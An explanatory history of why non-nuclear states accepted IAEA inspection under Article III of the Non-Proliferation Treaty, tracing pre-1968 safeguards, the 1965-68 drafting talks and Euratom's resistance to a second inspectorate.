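# Why non-nuclear states accepted inspection under Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

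## What does Article III require, and what inspections existed before it?

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States opened it for signature on 1 July 1968, and it entered into force on 5 March 1970. States without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them. Article III also requires these states, but not those that already had nuclear weapons, to open their civil nuclear industry to inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA, a Vienna body founded in 1957, both promotes nuclear energy and inspects it. Its inspections, and the records and measurements that support them, are called safeguards.

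Several industrial countries disliked this arrangement, and West Germany, Italy and Japan did not ratify the treaty until 1975 or later. A common explanation is that they eventually accepted inspection in exchange for access to peaceful nuclear technology, which Article IV promises. Whether that explanation is right depends partly on how much Article III added to the inspection these countries already had.

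### The two classes of state

Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualify: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France (which first tested in 1960) and China (1964). Every other party is a "non-nuclear-weapon State", or non-nuclear state for short. A country that first tests a bomb after the cutoff cannot join the treaty as a nuclear-weapon state.

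Article I forbids the nuclear-weapon states to give anyone nuclear weapons or control of them, or to help or encourage a non-nuclear state to get them. Article II forbids non-nuclear states to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives, or to seek help in making them.

The promise not to make weapons is the one that inspectors can most easily check. George Bunn, who negotiated the treaty for the United States, writes in *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article* (2006) that the negotiators thought a ban on transfers would be very difficult to verify. Had the treaty existed before China's first test in 1964, it is hard to see how an inspector could have established that the Soviet Union had not given China a weapon design or the material for a bomb. Manufacture is easier to detect because it requires uranium or plutonium and plants to process them.

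Inspection extends to civil plants because the same materials can fuel reactors and make bombs. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to a few per cent and a weapon needs something like 90 per cent, but the same technology can produce both. Some of the uranium in reactor fuel turns into plutonium as the reactor runs, and a reprocessing plant can separate this plutonium chemically for use in new fuel or a weapon. Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that one American power reactor, Yankee, could produce more than 100 kilograms of plutonium a year (*International Agreements for Cooperation*, hearings, 1965). The Nagasaki bomb contained about six kilograms. Many research reactors ran on highly enriched uranium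 that could have been used in a weapon without further enrichment.

### The four paragraphs of Article III

Article III's main duty is in paragraph 1, which requires each non-nuclear state to accept safeguards under an agreement it negotiates with the IAEA. The safeguards' sole purpose is to verify that the state keeps its promises under the treaty, "with a view to preventing diversion". Diversion means moving nuclear material from its declared peaceful use to weapons or to an unknown purpose. The safeguards must cover "all source or special fissionable material in all peaceful nuclear activities" on the state's territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere. Source material is chiefly natural uranium and thorium; special fissionable material is chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium. Inspectors therefore follow the material rather than the building, and it stays under safeguards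 whether it is in a reactor, a fuel factory or a shed.

The word "peaceful" limits which activities paragraph 1 covers. Article II prohibits nuclear explosives but not every military use of nuclear energy. On the usual reading, a non-nuclear state could therefore fuel a submarine's reactor without violating the treaty, and that fuel would fall outside paragraph 1.

Paragraph 2 deals with exports and binds every party, including the nuclear-weapon states. No party may supply a non-nuclear state, for peaceful purposes, with source or special fissionable material, or with equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce special fissionable material, unless the material comes under safeguards. The rule also covers sales to states that never signed the treaty, though the wording leaves some doubt about whether such a buyer must accept inspection of all its nuclear material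 or only the material involved in the sale. In a paper printed with the 1965 hearings, the staff of the US Atomic Energy Commission had warned that competition among suppliers over safeguards would be a major threat to the system, because a supplier with looser requirements could win the order. Paragraph 2 removed that advantage among parties to the treaty.

Paragraph 3 protects the inspected states by requiring that safeguards respect Article IV, "avoid hampering the economic or technological development of the Parties", and leave room for international trade in nuclear material and equipment. It also refers to a principle in the treaty's preamble, that inspectors should follow the flow of material with instruments "at certain strategic points". These are selected places in a plant where measuring the material is enough to know what has passed through, so inspectors don't need to go through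 the rest of the plant. The IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards System (1965, as Provisionally Extended in 1966 and 1968)* (1968) already obliged the agency to avoid hampering a state's "economic or technical development" and to take every precaution to protect commercial secrets, but it did not include the principle of strategic points.

Paragraph 4 requires non-nuclear states to conclude their agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other States", which allowed the members of the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) to negotiate as a group. Talks had to begin within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force, that is, by 1 September 1970, and each agreement had to take effect within eighteen months of the start of talks. A state that ratified after the 180 days had to start talks by the day it ratified, so a state that had signed but not ratified faced no deadline.

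### Inspection before 1968

International inspection of civil nuclear plants began as a condition of supply. David Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997) traces the IAEA to a speech that President Dwight Eisenhower made to the United Nations General Assembly on 8 December 1953. Fischer helped negotiate the agency's founding statute and then worked there for decades. The speech led to Atoms for Peace, an American programme to share civil nuclear technology with other countries. An international agency would take years to set up, so in the meantime the United States wrote inspection rights into its agreements with the countries it supplied.

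The first of these agreements, in 1955, covered only research reactors and small amounts of uranium enriched to no more than 20 per cent, which had little or no military value. Power reactors produced plutonium, so from 1956 the Americans asked for much more control. Their inspectors obtained a right of access "at all times and to all places and data" as necessary to account for the material. The United States could also require records and approve plant designs and reprocessing methods. Under a principle that officials called "pursuit", safeguards applied to whatever the customer produced with the supplied reactor or fuel, then to whatever it produced with that, and so on.

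The 1965 hearings describe a typical visit. The American embassy notified the host government about three weeks ahead. The inspectors compared the country's records with their own, went to the plant, counted the fuel elements in storage and checked serial numbers where they had them. They scanned selected elements with a gamma-ray spectrometer to confirm that the uranium was enriched. They checked used fuel under water for Cerenkov radiation, the blue glow that fuel gives off after it has been in a working reactor. They usually could not measure the fuel inside a running reactor directly, so they inferred it from the power level and the temperature and flow of the cooling water. At laboratories and fuel factories they weighed material and took samples home for analysis. The commission's staff called on-site inspection the "crucial element" because a government bent on diversion would presumably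 have to keep a false set of books.

The IAEA was slower to start. Fischer recalled that in 1957 and for several years afterwards, the agency had no safeguards and nothing to apply them to. Its first rules, of 1961, dealt with small reactors, and it extended them to large ones in 1964. It then replaced them with *The Agency's Safeguards System (1965)*, known by its document number, INFCIRC/66, which its board approved on 28 September 1965. Meanwhile, the United States had begun to hand over its own inspections to the IAEA, starting with Japan in a three-way agreement of 23 September 1963. By April 1965 the IAEA had taken over American safeguards in twelve countries.

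Under INFCIRC/66, the IAEA inspected individual projects when it had supplied them, when the parties to a supply deal asked it to, or when a state volunteered a plant. How often inspectors visited a reactor depended on the amount of material, measured in effective kilograms, a unit that gives more weight to material closer to being usable in a bomb. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more, the weight in kilograms is multiplied by the square of the enrichment. A tonne of reactor fuel at 3 per cent comes to 1,000 × 0.03², or 0.9 effective kilograms, nearly the same as 1.1 kilograms of uranium at 90 per cent. A reactor with up to one effective kilogram had no routine inspections. Above that, the maximum rose in steps to twelve a year, and beyond 60 effective kilograms inspectors could come at any time.

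These rules left a good deal of nuclear activity uninspected. A country that had built its own reprocessing plant might run both safeguarded and unsafeguarded fuel through it. It could agree with the IAEA that inspectors would stay in the storage area until the safeguarded fuel moved into the plant. If the operators could not keep the two lots apart, the inspectors followed the whole run, and afterward the state and the agency chose which share of the product would remain under safeguards. The state could legally keep the rest without inspection. A country that built a reactor without foreign help and fuelled it with its own uranium did not have to accept IAEA safeguards on it.

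Six Western European countries (Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands) founded Euratom in 1957, and its safeguards were in operation from 1958, before the IAEA's. The *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016), which includes later amendments, requires the Commission, Euratom's executive, to satisfy itself that nuclear materials "are not diverted from their intended uses as declared by the users". Its inspectors have access at all times to places, data and people. If someone refuses them entry, the Commission can apply to the president of the European Court of Justice, who must decide within three days. A company that breaks the rules faces penalties from a warning to the loss of its nuclear material, whereas the IAEA had no comparable power over private firms.

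Euratom, though, checked whether users had told the truth about how they intended to use the material, and a military use was acceptable. Its safeguards did not cover material being processed for defence or held in a military establishment. That suited France, which was building nuclear weapons.

Article III required every non-nuclear state that joined the treaty to put all its peaceful nuclear material under IAEA safeguards, including material it had mined, enriched or bred itself, even if it had never bought a reactor from abroad. Euratom's inspectors already covered civil material generally, but only for six neighbours who were inspecting one another. The 1967 Tlatelolco Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America, adopted comprehensive safeguards for a region, but nobody had asked the whole world to accept them. In 1965 the Atomic Energy Commission's staff wrote that most inspections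 so far had been of comparatively small facilities, largely reactors, and that there was little experience of the fuel factories and reprocessing plants where material is easiest to remove.

Accepting Article III was therefore a bigger step for some states than for others. The IAEA had inspected Japan since 1963, but only what the United States had supplied. West Germany already had inspectors in its plants, and now faced a second set from an agency that could employ Soviet nationals.

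### From signature to ratification

Inspections could begin only after a state had ratified the treaty and concluded an agreement with the IAEA. The agency needed a standard text for these agreements, which was the model agreement of 1971 (INFCIRC/153). According to Bunn, Euratom's non-nuclear members delayed ratifying until they were satisfied with the new rules. Euratom then made an agreement with the IAEA, published in the Dutch official treaty series (Tractatenblad, 1973). West Germany deposited its ratification on 2 May 1975 (*Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, United Nations Treaty Series, 1976). Japan signed a month before the treaty took effect and took six more years to ratify it (*Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, Overheid.nl, a Dutch government database).

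| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 December 1953 | Eisenhower's speech to the United Nations leads to Atoms for Peace |
| 1957 | The IAEA begins work; six West European states found Euratom |
| 28 September 1965 | The IAEA's board approves its project-by-project safeguards rules (INFCIRC/66) |
| 1 July 1968 | The Non-Proliferation Treaty opens for signature |
| 5 March 1970 | The treaty enters into force |
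| 1971 | The IAEA adopts the model agreement for Article III (INFCIRC/153) |
| 1973 | Euratom and its non-nuclear members conclude their safeguards agreement with the IAEA |
| 2 May 1975 | West Germany ratifies |
| 8 June 1976 | Japan ratifies |

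## How was the text agreed between 1965 and 1968?

Article III began in August 1965 as a single sentence that did not oblige any government to admit inspectors. Negotiators took almost two and a half years to turn it into four binding paragraphs, and they spent most of that time on whether IAEA inspectors would enter plants that Euratom already inspected.

The bargaining centred on the Geneva disarmament committee, which had five members from NATO, five from the Warsaw Pact and eight from neither alliance. The United States and the Soviet Union chaired it jointly and tried to settle a text between themselves before the others could amend it. France left its seat empty, so Italy was the only Euratom member taking part. West Germany and Japan had no seats and followed the talks largely through American diplomats.

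The American delegation came from the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), where William Foster was director, Adrian Fisher his deputy and George Bunn general counsel. ACDA's secret history of the negotiations is now public as the U.S. State Department's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration* (2018). It follows the diplomatic cables almost day by day, so it is a useful check on what the participants remembered.

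### The weak article of 1965 and the failed amendment of 1966

ACDA wanted compulsory inspection from the start. In July 1965 Foster gave the senior officials who set American arms control policy two versions of a safeguards article. The first would have required non-nuclear states to accept IAEA or similar safeguards on their nuclear activities. The second was only a request for all parties to cooperate, and he meant to fall back on it if the first drove non-nuclear states away.

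The American delegation in Geneva dropped the stronger version before putting it to any of those states, because America's allies objected that non-nuclear countries would reject compulsory inspection as discriminatory. Under the American draft treaty of 17 August 1965, each party would instead "cooperate in facilitating the application" of IAEA "or equivalent international safeguards" to peaceful nuclear activities. Bunn recalls Foster admitting to the committee that the article did not contain "precise or completely-formulated obligations". Glenn Seaborg, whose Atomic Energy Commission had wanted the stronger version, was "dismayed". He suggested that Sweden or another neutral country propose the stronger version so that the United States could endorse it.

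The 1965 sentence applied to every party, with or without nuclear weapons. The Americans made the duty unequal when they tried to make it compulsory. The Soviet draft of 24 September 1965 had no safeguards article.

According to the cables, the United States submitted amendments on 21 March 1966 about control of nuclear weapons and the definition of a nuclear-weapon state, but left the 1965 sentence on safeguards unchanged. ACDA had also written a stronger safeguards article, which it hoped to submit on 5 April but never did. The cables do not support Bunn's account that when the United States submitted a new draft in 1966, "it left out the inspection article altogether". Bunn was writing forty years later and may have been thinking of the draft of August 1967, which had a blank where Article III belonged.

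That failure came from a difficulty that returned in every later round. General Burns of Canada wanted all parties, including the nuclear-weapon states, to accept inspection of their peaceful activities. Lord Chalfont replied that Britain could not, because inspectors would gain access to its military programme. The Italian ambassador, Francesco Cavalletti, opposed any change to the 1965 wording. Britain therefore would not accept equal inspection, while Italy and, at that point, Canada would not accept unequal inspection. In late July 1966 the Canadians accepted a revised article, but the British did not want it submitted yet, so Fisher described its contents in a speech.

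The American government did not yet regard inspection as essential either. In February 1966 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, agreed that the article should be stronger but did not want it to block "an otherwise acceptable non-proliferation treaty". Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, took the same view. Pressure to do more came from Seaborg's commission and from Congress. Senator John Pastore, who led a resolution in support of a treaty, also proposed that the nuclear powers should supply fissionable material to other countries only under safeguards. That idea became paragraph 2 of Article III.

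### Why Moscow ignored inspection and then demanded it

When Foster and the Soviet ambassador, Alexei Roshchin, began negotiating in New York in the autumn of 1966, Roshchin asked whether the treaty needed safeguards at all. Foster answered that the US Senate would not approve it without them.

Soviet diplomats cared far more about a multilateral nuclear force that NATO had discussed, in which West Germany would share ownership of nuclear missiles with its allies. They wanted a treaty that made this impossible. Roshchin did not hand over a draft that imposed IAEA safeguards on all non-nuclear parties until 17 November 1966, when the two sides were close to agreement on nuclear sharing. Poland and Czechoslovakia had made this easier in September by offering to accept IAEA inspection if West Germany did the same. East Germany made a similar offer, on condition that the IAEA admit it as a member.

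Even then, the Soviet demand was conditional. On 25 November Roshchin told the Americans that the safeguards article had been their idea and that Moscow was still willing to leave it out. A week later Roland Timerbaev, of his delegation, said that Moscow now thought safeguards desirable, but in February 1967 Roshchin again offered a treaty without them. Bunn writes that the Soviets insisted on IAEA inspection in every Euratom country except France. The record supports this only as a demand about who should inspect if anyone did, and does not show that Moscow would have refused a treaty without inspection. In March 1967 Foster told the West German chancellor, Kurt Georg Kiesinger, that the insistence on safeguards came from the United States and some of its allies. He had an interest in saying so, since many Germans suspected a Soviet-American deal at their expense, but the cables support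 him.

Moscow would not accept Euratom as the inspector. Roshchin thought this would mean members of the same military bloc inspecting one another. Oleg Grinevsky, his deputy, warned that if Western Europe kept the IAEA out, the East Europeans might set up a "socialist Euratom". The objection had support outside the Soviet bloc. The Egyptian ambassador told the Americans that the nonaligned countries could never accept IAEA inspection for themselves if Western Europe had only Euratom inspection.

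The Soviet Union nevertheless refused inspection of its own civil plants. One defence of this position is that a government able to produce plutonium for bombs lawfully has little reason to divert it from a power station. Fisher used similar reasoning in July 1966, when he told the committee that inspecting the nuclear powers' peaceful activities would not be useful unless they also agreed to stop producing material for weapons. India replied that they should agree to stop. Secrecy also mattered, as Moscow had refused in wider disarmament talks to let anyone verify the forces each side kept. But Britain had also refused inspection on security grounds, so the exemption suited more than one nuclear power.

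In a cable of 30 November 1966, Foster wrote that the United States could either drop the article or accept much of the Soviet position on it. He wanted to keep it, as a chance to bring IAEA inspectors into non-nuclear countries on both sides of the Iron Curtain. Seaborg agreed, though his commission had long worked with Euratom. A circular to American embassies in January 1967 gave two further reasons. The treaty was the only foreseeable way to cover plants that countries built for themselves "before large quantities of plutonium are produced in many countries". The circular also claimed that the treaty would bring the Soviet Union closer to accepting verification of arms control agreements. This was optimistic, since the article would not require inspections of Soviet plants.

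Some State Department officials were willing to drop the article. Bunn attributes this to their concern for relations with West Germany and Italy, which were under strain. In February 1967 Kiesinger spoke publicly of "nuclear complicity" between Washington and Moscow. The American ambassador in Bonn reported that fears of abandonment there had reached "disturbing proportions". West Germany's disarmament commissioner, Swidbert Schnippenkoetter, had already said that it would be better to leave safeguards out. If the main American aim was to have the non-nuclear allies promise not to build bombs, an article that might keep them from signing seemed not worth including. But Pastore doubted that the Senate would approve a treaty without it.

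### The American drafts of early 1967

The Americans sent their allies a new draft on 30 January 1967. It required non-nuclear states to accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities "as soon as practicable" and did not mention Euratom. The plan was for the IAEA to make arrangements first with countries such as India, Sweden and Israel, and then with Euratom's members. Euratom's governments objected, partly because of the cost of two inspectorates and the advantage to France, which would escape IAEA inspection. Roshchin also objected, because "as soon as practicable" set no deadline. Foster told him that the IAEA could not start immediately because it had only twelve inspectors.

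Early in March, Rusk decided that the IAEA might check Euratom's safeguards instead of replacing them. Fisher, in *Memorandum From the Acting Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, told him that this would be a mistake. Fisher thought West Germany would accept direct IAEA safeguards if the text met some of its objections, and he attached a version with three changes:

- The article would state its purpose, which was to prevent the use of civil material for weapons.
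- If a country bought a specialised machine abroad, safeguards would apply to the fissionable material that it produced with the machine, and not to the machine.
- Every duty in the article would have the same transition period of up to three years.

He also feared losing the article altogether. If Washington and its allies agreed on a text and Moscow rejected it, there would be "increasing pressure from both allies and Soviets to drop the safeguards article", according to a draft memorandum for President Johnson. Fisher's objection is curious, because Bunn credits him, as ACDA's deputy director, with the idea that the IAEA could check Euratom's work as an outside accountant checks a company's books. Perhaps he liked the idea better as an interpretation than as treaty language the Soviets would have to sign.

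Rusk's plan prevailed, and Fisher's three changes went into the same text. The draft the Americans gave their allies on 31 March allowed either IAEA safeguards or another international system "generally consistent therewith" that the IAEA could verify. The two organisations had three years to agree on how the verification would work. If they failed, IAEA safeguards would apply automatically, a provision diplomats called the "guillotine". The Americans also added a paragraph to the preamble supporting research on automating inspection, after West Germany's science minister, Gerhard Stoltenberg, asked Foster whether machines could do some of the inspectors' work.

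The committee met again in May, but the chairmen still had no agreed Article III. Both had earlier disliked the idea of submitting a treaty without it. In February Roshchin would not ask Moscow to approve an incomplete draft, and in March Foster worried that the allies would think they were no longer under pressure. Nevertheless, on 24 August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted separate but identical drafts with Article III blank.

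### Six disputed points

Two days later Foster explained to Roshchin why the Soviet version of the article would not work for Euratom. Under the Euratom treaty, the organisation owned the special fissionable material in its members' civil plants. Even officials of the host country could not inspect four plants without Euratom's consent. If Moscow wanted those plants and that material under IAEA safeguards, the IAEA would have to make an agreement with Euratom.

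Within days, two Soviet delegates, M. V. Antyasov and V. V. Shustov, invited Bunn and his colleague Culver Gleysteen to talk. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State* (1967) lists six things the Americans found missing from the Soviet article, along with the Soviet replies. On 1 September Roshchin gave Foster a new text that dealt with all six.

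| Point | American draft | Soviet position in late August | Text of 1 September 1967 | Who gave way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Opening statement that safeguards prevent diversion of fissionable material | No statement that mentions material without also mentioning facilities | The "exclusive purpose" is to verify treaty obligations | Both: Moscow accepted a purpose clause, Washington the Soviet wording |
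| Facilities or material | Safeguards on material | Safeguards on "nuclear activities", including facilities | Safeguards on material, with procedures that extend to facilities holding it | Mainly the Soviet Union |
| Euratom | IAEA verifies other international systems | No mention of any other system | States may reach agreements "individually or together with other States" | Both |
| Transition | Three years | Eighteen months | Talks begin within 180 days and finish within eighteen months | Both |
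| Exports | Detailed clause on material and specialised equipment | A less precise clause | American clause in substance | The Soviet Union |
| Development | Safeguards must not hamper economic or technological development | No provision | American clause in substance | The Soviet Union |

Whether safeguards applied to facilities or to material would determine where inspectors could go. IAEA safeguards already covered both, and the Soviets wanted the treaty to do the same. Foster replied that bombs are made from material. Inspectors could still enter a plant that stored or used it. He asked whether Moscow would accept safeguards on all source or special fissionable material "in all peaceful nuclear activities". That compromise, which combined terms from both sides, is in the final treaty.

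The Soviets still wanted the term "principal nuclear facility", which the IAEA used for reactors and for plants that enrich, reprocess or otherwise handle nuclear material. Their text of 1 September therefore extended safeguards procedures to facilities "containing or to contain such materials". The words "or to contain" would have given inspectors a claim to inspect a new enrichment plant before any uranium arrived. At that stage the plant holds only machinery, so an article confined to material would have given them very little to check.

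The Soviet side adopted the American clause on exports almost word for word. Japan had wanted to go further and ban nuclear sales to any country that stayed outside the treaty. Bunn told the Japanese that this would cause trouble with France, which was unlikely to join, and therefore with West Germany, which worked closely with France. The clause instead allows such sales under safeguards.

The two deadlines for negotiating with the IAEA came from the Latin American Treaty of Tlatelolco, which had opened for signature in February 1967. Together they allowed about two years, between the American and Soviet figures. But the Soviets refused to borrow that treaty's opening words, which commit each party only to negotiate an agreement. They wanted a promise to accept safeguards, which Article III includes.

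Foster, the chief American negotiator, saw an advantage in this timetable and recommended it to Rusk before the article was finished. The second part of ACDA's history, which the U.S. State Department (2018) released as a separate document, summarises his advice of 1 September that the new text had no guillotine and that Euratom's members could hold back ratification "if negotiations became sticky". They did so in the 1970s.

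### The talks without instructions

In the cables, the text of 1 September appears as a Soviet proposal. Roshchin presents it, and Foster politely replies that he is not sure Washington will find it satisfactory. Even ACDA's secret history calls it the "Soviet compromise".

Bunn gives a different account. He had orders not to go beyond existing American positions on safeguards, and the Soviet delegates had no authority to change theirs. He wrote a draft anyway, drawing on the Latin American treaty, the IAEA's safeguards rules, earlier American drafts, the accountant idea, and a suggestion from Timerbaev, whom he had come to know on walks in the mountains near Geneva. Bunn showed the draft to Foster but did not send it to Washington. The two delegations then revised it together and agreed that the Americans would report it to Washington as a Soviet draft and the Soviets would report it to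 Moscow as an American one.

The trick was useful because Bunn's cables went to many officials in Washington, including those who opposed any move that Euratom had not approved. Officials could consider a Soviet proposal on its merits, but they would have asked who had authorised an American one. According to Bunn, Foster told Rusk privately what had really happened.

Several details in the record fit this account. Roshchin said on 1 September that he had not discussed the text with Moscow, and almost two weeks later the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, said that his government had not yet accepted it. Much of the wording is also American. For example, the phrase "especially designed or prepared" appears in Fisher's memorandum of March. This does not prove joint authorship, since the Soviets could have copied the phrase from drafts they had seen, but it makes Bunn's version easy to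 believe. His claims about what the Soviet delegates told Moscow are harder to check, and the evidence for them depends on Bunn himself.

Bunn says that Timerbaev proposed letting countries accept IAEA safeguards "either individually or together with other states". The telegram names Antyasov and Shustov as the Soviet side in the talks and does not mention him, but Bunn does not say that Timerbaev was one of the two. The telegram supports a Soviet origin for the phrase. The Soviet delegates said that Moscow would reject the word "multilateral", which they had used in an earlier suggestion, but that "individually or together with other states" might be acceptable. They also understood that Euratom would negotiate on its members' behalf. The Soviet Union could thus allow Euratom a role without naming it in the treaty.

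### From the September text to the vote

The State Department sent the text to the allies and pointed out how far the Soviets had moved. At a NATO meeting on 13 September, the West German ambassador, Wilhelm Grewe, called it the first sign that the Soviet Union understood safeguards. But he preferred the American draft because it had explicitly provided, as the new text did not, that the IAEA would verify Euratom's system. He also disliked the extension to facilities, and he doubted that "together with other States" could cover Euratom, which was a supranational body rather than a group of states. Italy's representative complained that two years was too short and thought the text still contained the guillotine in a disguised form.

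The Belgians and the Dutch, who favoured the treaty, worried about a phrase in the September text, which applied safeguards to a non-nuclear state's nuclear activities "carried out by it anywhere". That might include a plant that Belgium or West Germany helped to run in France, which would not have to admit the IAEA. Euratom could then argue that its members could not sign without breaking their obligations to one another. The Soviets had told the Americans that the IAEA would not inspect a joint Franco-German facility at Grenoble, but the text did not make that clear. The American delegation suggested replacing the phrase with a reference to the state's "control".

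More than three months of proposals followed. Euratom settled on five principles in October, the Americans made a new offer on 2 November, and Roshchin responded with his own suggestion a week later. When the committee's session closed on 14 December, it still had no agreed text for the article. The two chairmen submitted a complete treaty on 18 January 1968.

The delay between the September text and the signed treaty mostly benefited the states that would be inspected. The sentence that extended safeguards procedures to facilities was removed. Safeguards now apply "as set forth in an agreement" that each state negotiates with the IAEA, so the state has a say in how they work. Article III covers activities abroad only if they are under the state's control, and paragraph 3 now refers to the principle of strategic points. One change went against these states. In the September text, non-nuclear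 states "may conclude" agreements with the IAEA, but in the treaty they "shall".

The committee's other members could then debate a complete article for the first time, but they had only a few weeks. The chairmen revised the treaty on 11 March 1968, and the session ended three days later. Most of the changes that non-nuclear states won in Geneva concerned other articles, including Mexico's proposals on peaceful nuclear energy, which shaped Article IV.

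The UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty on 12 June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against, and France, India and Brazil were among those that abstained. Japan and Italy voted in favour, though neither was ready to ratify. West Germany, whose factories had been the subject of much of the argument, had no vote because it did not join the United Nations until 1973.

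## Why did Euratom's members resist international inspectors, and what settled the dispute?

Euratom's members had refused outside inspectors once before, and the United States had given way. In 1958 Euratom signed an agreement to obtain American reactors and fuel. Washington normally insisted on outside control of such exports, but Euratom wanted to use its own inspectors, partly to keep commercial secrets from American rivals. Ozga (2001), in *The Principles of Nuclear Control*, found that the American negotiators expected Euratom to break off the talks rather than admit American or IAEA inspectors. They also feared that Japan and others would ask for the same treatment. The United States gave in because it wanted an integrated Western Europe and a market for its reactors. The IAEA's director general, Sterling Cole, complained that the United States now divided countries into those it trusted,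 those it trusted more and those it did not trust at all.

Article III threatened this arrangement, since five of Euratom's six members would have to admit the IAEA and France would not.

### The case against a second inspectorate

By 1967 Euratom had inspected its members' civil plants for most of a decade. Operators declared the technical features of each plant, kept accounts of their material and reported their stocks every month. The Commission compared what one plant shipped with what the next one received. It dealt with operators directly and imposed its rules by regulation, whereas the IAEA had to negotiate with each state. In the early years some companies filed their reports late or not at all. Even so, IAEA inspectors would largely be asking the same operators for the same figures and measuring the same material again.

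France would be outside the IAEA's control, which made the problem worse because Euratom had created a common market in nuclear materials and specialised equipment. The agency would have a reason to check fuel shipments across the Rhine, between countries that were trying to remove barriers to trade. A factory in Baden would have two sets of inspectors, while its competitor in Alsace would have one. Schrafstetter (1999), in *Die dritte Atommacht*, cites a conversation of December 1967 in which Willy Brandt, the West German foreign minister, told the Americans that many firms would move to France to escape the IAEA. She concludes that France had no interest in taking Euratom's side.

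Some of the resistance came from distrust of the Soviet bloc and resentment of unequal treatment, and had little to do with cost or trade. In 1958 Max Kohnstamm, a Euratom official, told the Americans that IAEA inspection would mean "inviting into the heart of Europe" neighbours "whom neither of us trust", by which he meant the Soviet Union and its allies. Two years earlier Jean Monnet, whose committee had promoted Euratom, had called it "intolerable" that Europe should be subject to control while the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and Canada were not. Both remarks, which Ozga quotes, predate Article III by about a decade, so the aversion to the IAEA cannot have been just a reaction to how the superpowers drafted the treaty.

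### The charge of self-inspection

Moscow charged that Euratom's members would be inspecting themselves. According to Schrafstetter, it particularly feared that West Germany would find a loophole for nuclear ambitions. In *Intelligence Note from Thomas L. Hughes to the Acting Secretary*, Hughes (1967) reported that Soviet officials were also objecting to an American reading of the treaty under which a united Western Europe could have nuclear weapons. If a united Western Europe did acquire them, Euratom's inspectors would be working for a nuclear power.

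Some Western officials shared Moscow's objection to Euratom inspecting its own members. Spurgeon Keeny of the White House staff wrote in June 1967 that this was "clearly self-inspection" and would invite imitations such as a "Sovatom" or an "Arabatom". Although Britain was applying to join the European Community and needed German support, Lord Chalfont told the Geneva committee that the treaty "must not be the subject of self-policing". He then assured Euratom's representatives in Brussels that Britain would sign nothing that obstructed European nuclear cooperation.

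Taken literally, the charge was unfair. The inspectors in German plants worked for the Commission, not for the West German government. France had supported Euratom partly because it feared a German bomb, so it had a strong reason to want those inspections done properly.

Nobody outside Euratom could confirm that its safeguards worked. The 1958 agreement entitled the United States to verify them, but when American officials tried, Euratom steered them to its headquarters, where they could study inspection techniques but could not read the records or the inspection reports. It also refused to let them visit plants to compare the material there with its records, saying this would infringe its sovereignty. By 1967 the US Atomic Energy Commission had concluded that it could not evaluate Euratom's safeguards. Ozga presents this as an American disappointment, but it is also the best evidence for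 the Soviet position, because Moscow could hardly trust safeguards whose records Euratom withheld even from its main supplier and protector.

### Where the members stood

Euratom's members never agreed on Article III. Bunn recalls that Belgium and the Netherlands supported a treaty even if it brought more inspection than Euratom already carried out, and that Luxembourg had little influence. All three reacted favourably to the September 1967 text, as did Japan, which had been sceptical of a special role for Euratom.

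Italy and West Germany held out partly over inspection and partly because, Bunn writes, both were unsure whether they wanted to give up the right to acquire nuclear weapons someday. In a March 1967 memorandum, the West German government argued that the treaty must not interfere with European unification or the peaceful use of nuclear energy. Later that year it gave the Americans a long list of demands. Schrafstetter writes that Foster, Seaborg and Henry Smyth, the American representative at the IAEA, came to think that Bonn wanted the negotiations to fail. Perhaps some officials there did. But Brandt, whom Bunn credits with bringing West Germany round to the treaty, raised many of the same objections about trade and Euratom, so the objections do not show that a government was trying to avoid the treaty.

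The Commission had its own interests. Inspection was one of the few areas where it had real power over companies, and it could lose that power if the IAEA took over. It rejected the American draft of January 1967 and still opposed the September text when the Benelux countries were ready to accept it.

France stayed out of the argument over wording. According to an American telegram summarised in the archive entry *Pages 69-70 from rg 0380 ud-wx-1343-q container 3* (2023), the French ambassador said that his country would not sign the treaty but did not object if others did. France would not accept IAEA safeguards on its own plants. When the Americans asked about Euratom-owned plants in France, he was vague and promised to find out more.

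### Bookkeepers and auditors

The solution came from Adrian Fisher's analogy with company accounts. Euratom's inspectors would continue inspecting, like a firm's bookkeepers, while the IAEA, like an outside accountant, would periodically check whether their results were sound. When the Americans raised the idea with experts from the Euratom countries, some opposed it and others were interested.

The analogy left open how much the IAEA would check for itself. An accountant who only reads the ledgers can confirm that the sums are right but may miss a theft that the bookkeepers have covered up. To find it, he has to count the stock in the warehouse. Euratom's members could therefore agree to "verification" and hope that the IAEA would only check Euratom's records, while Moscow could agree to it and expect the IAEA to inspect the nuclear material itself.

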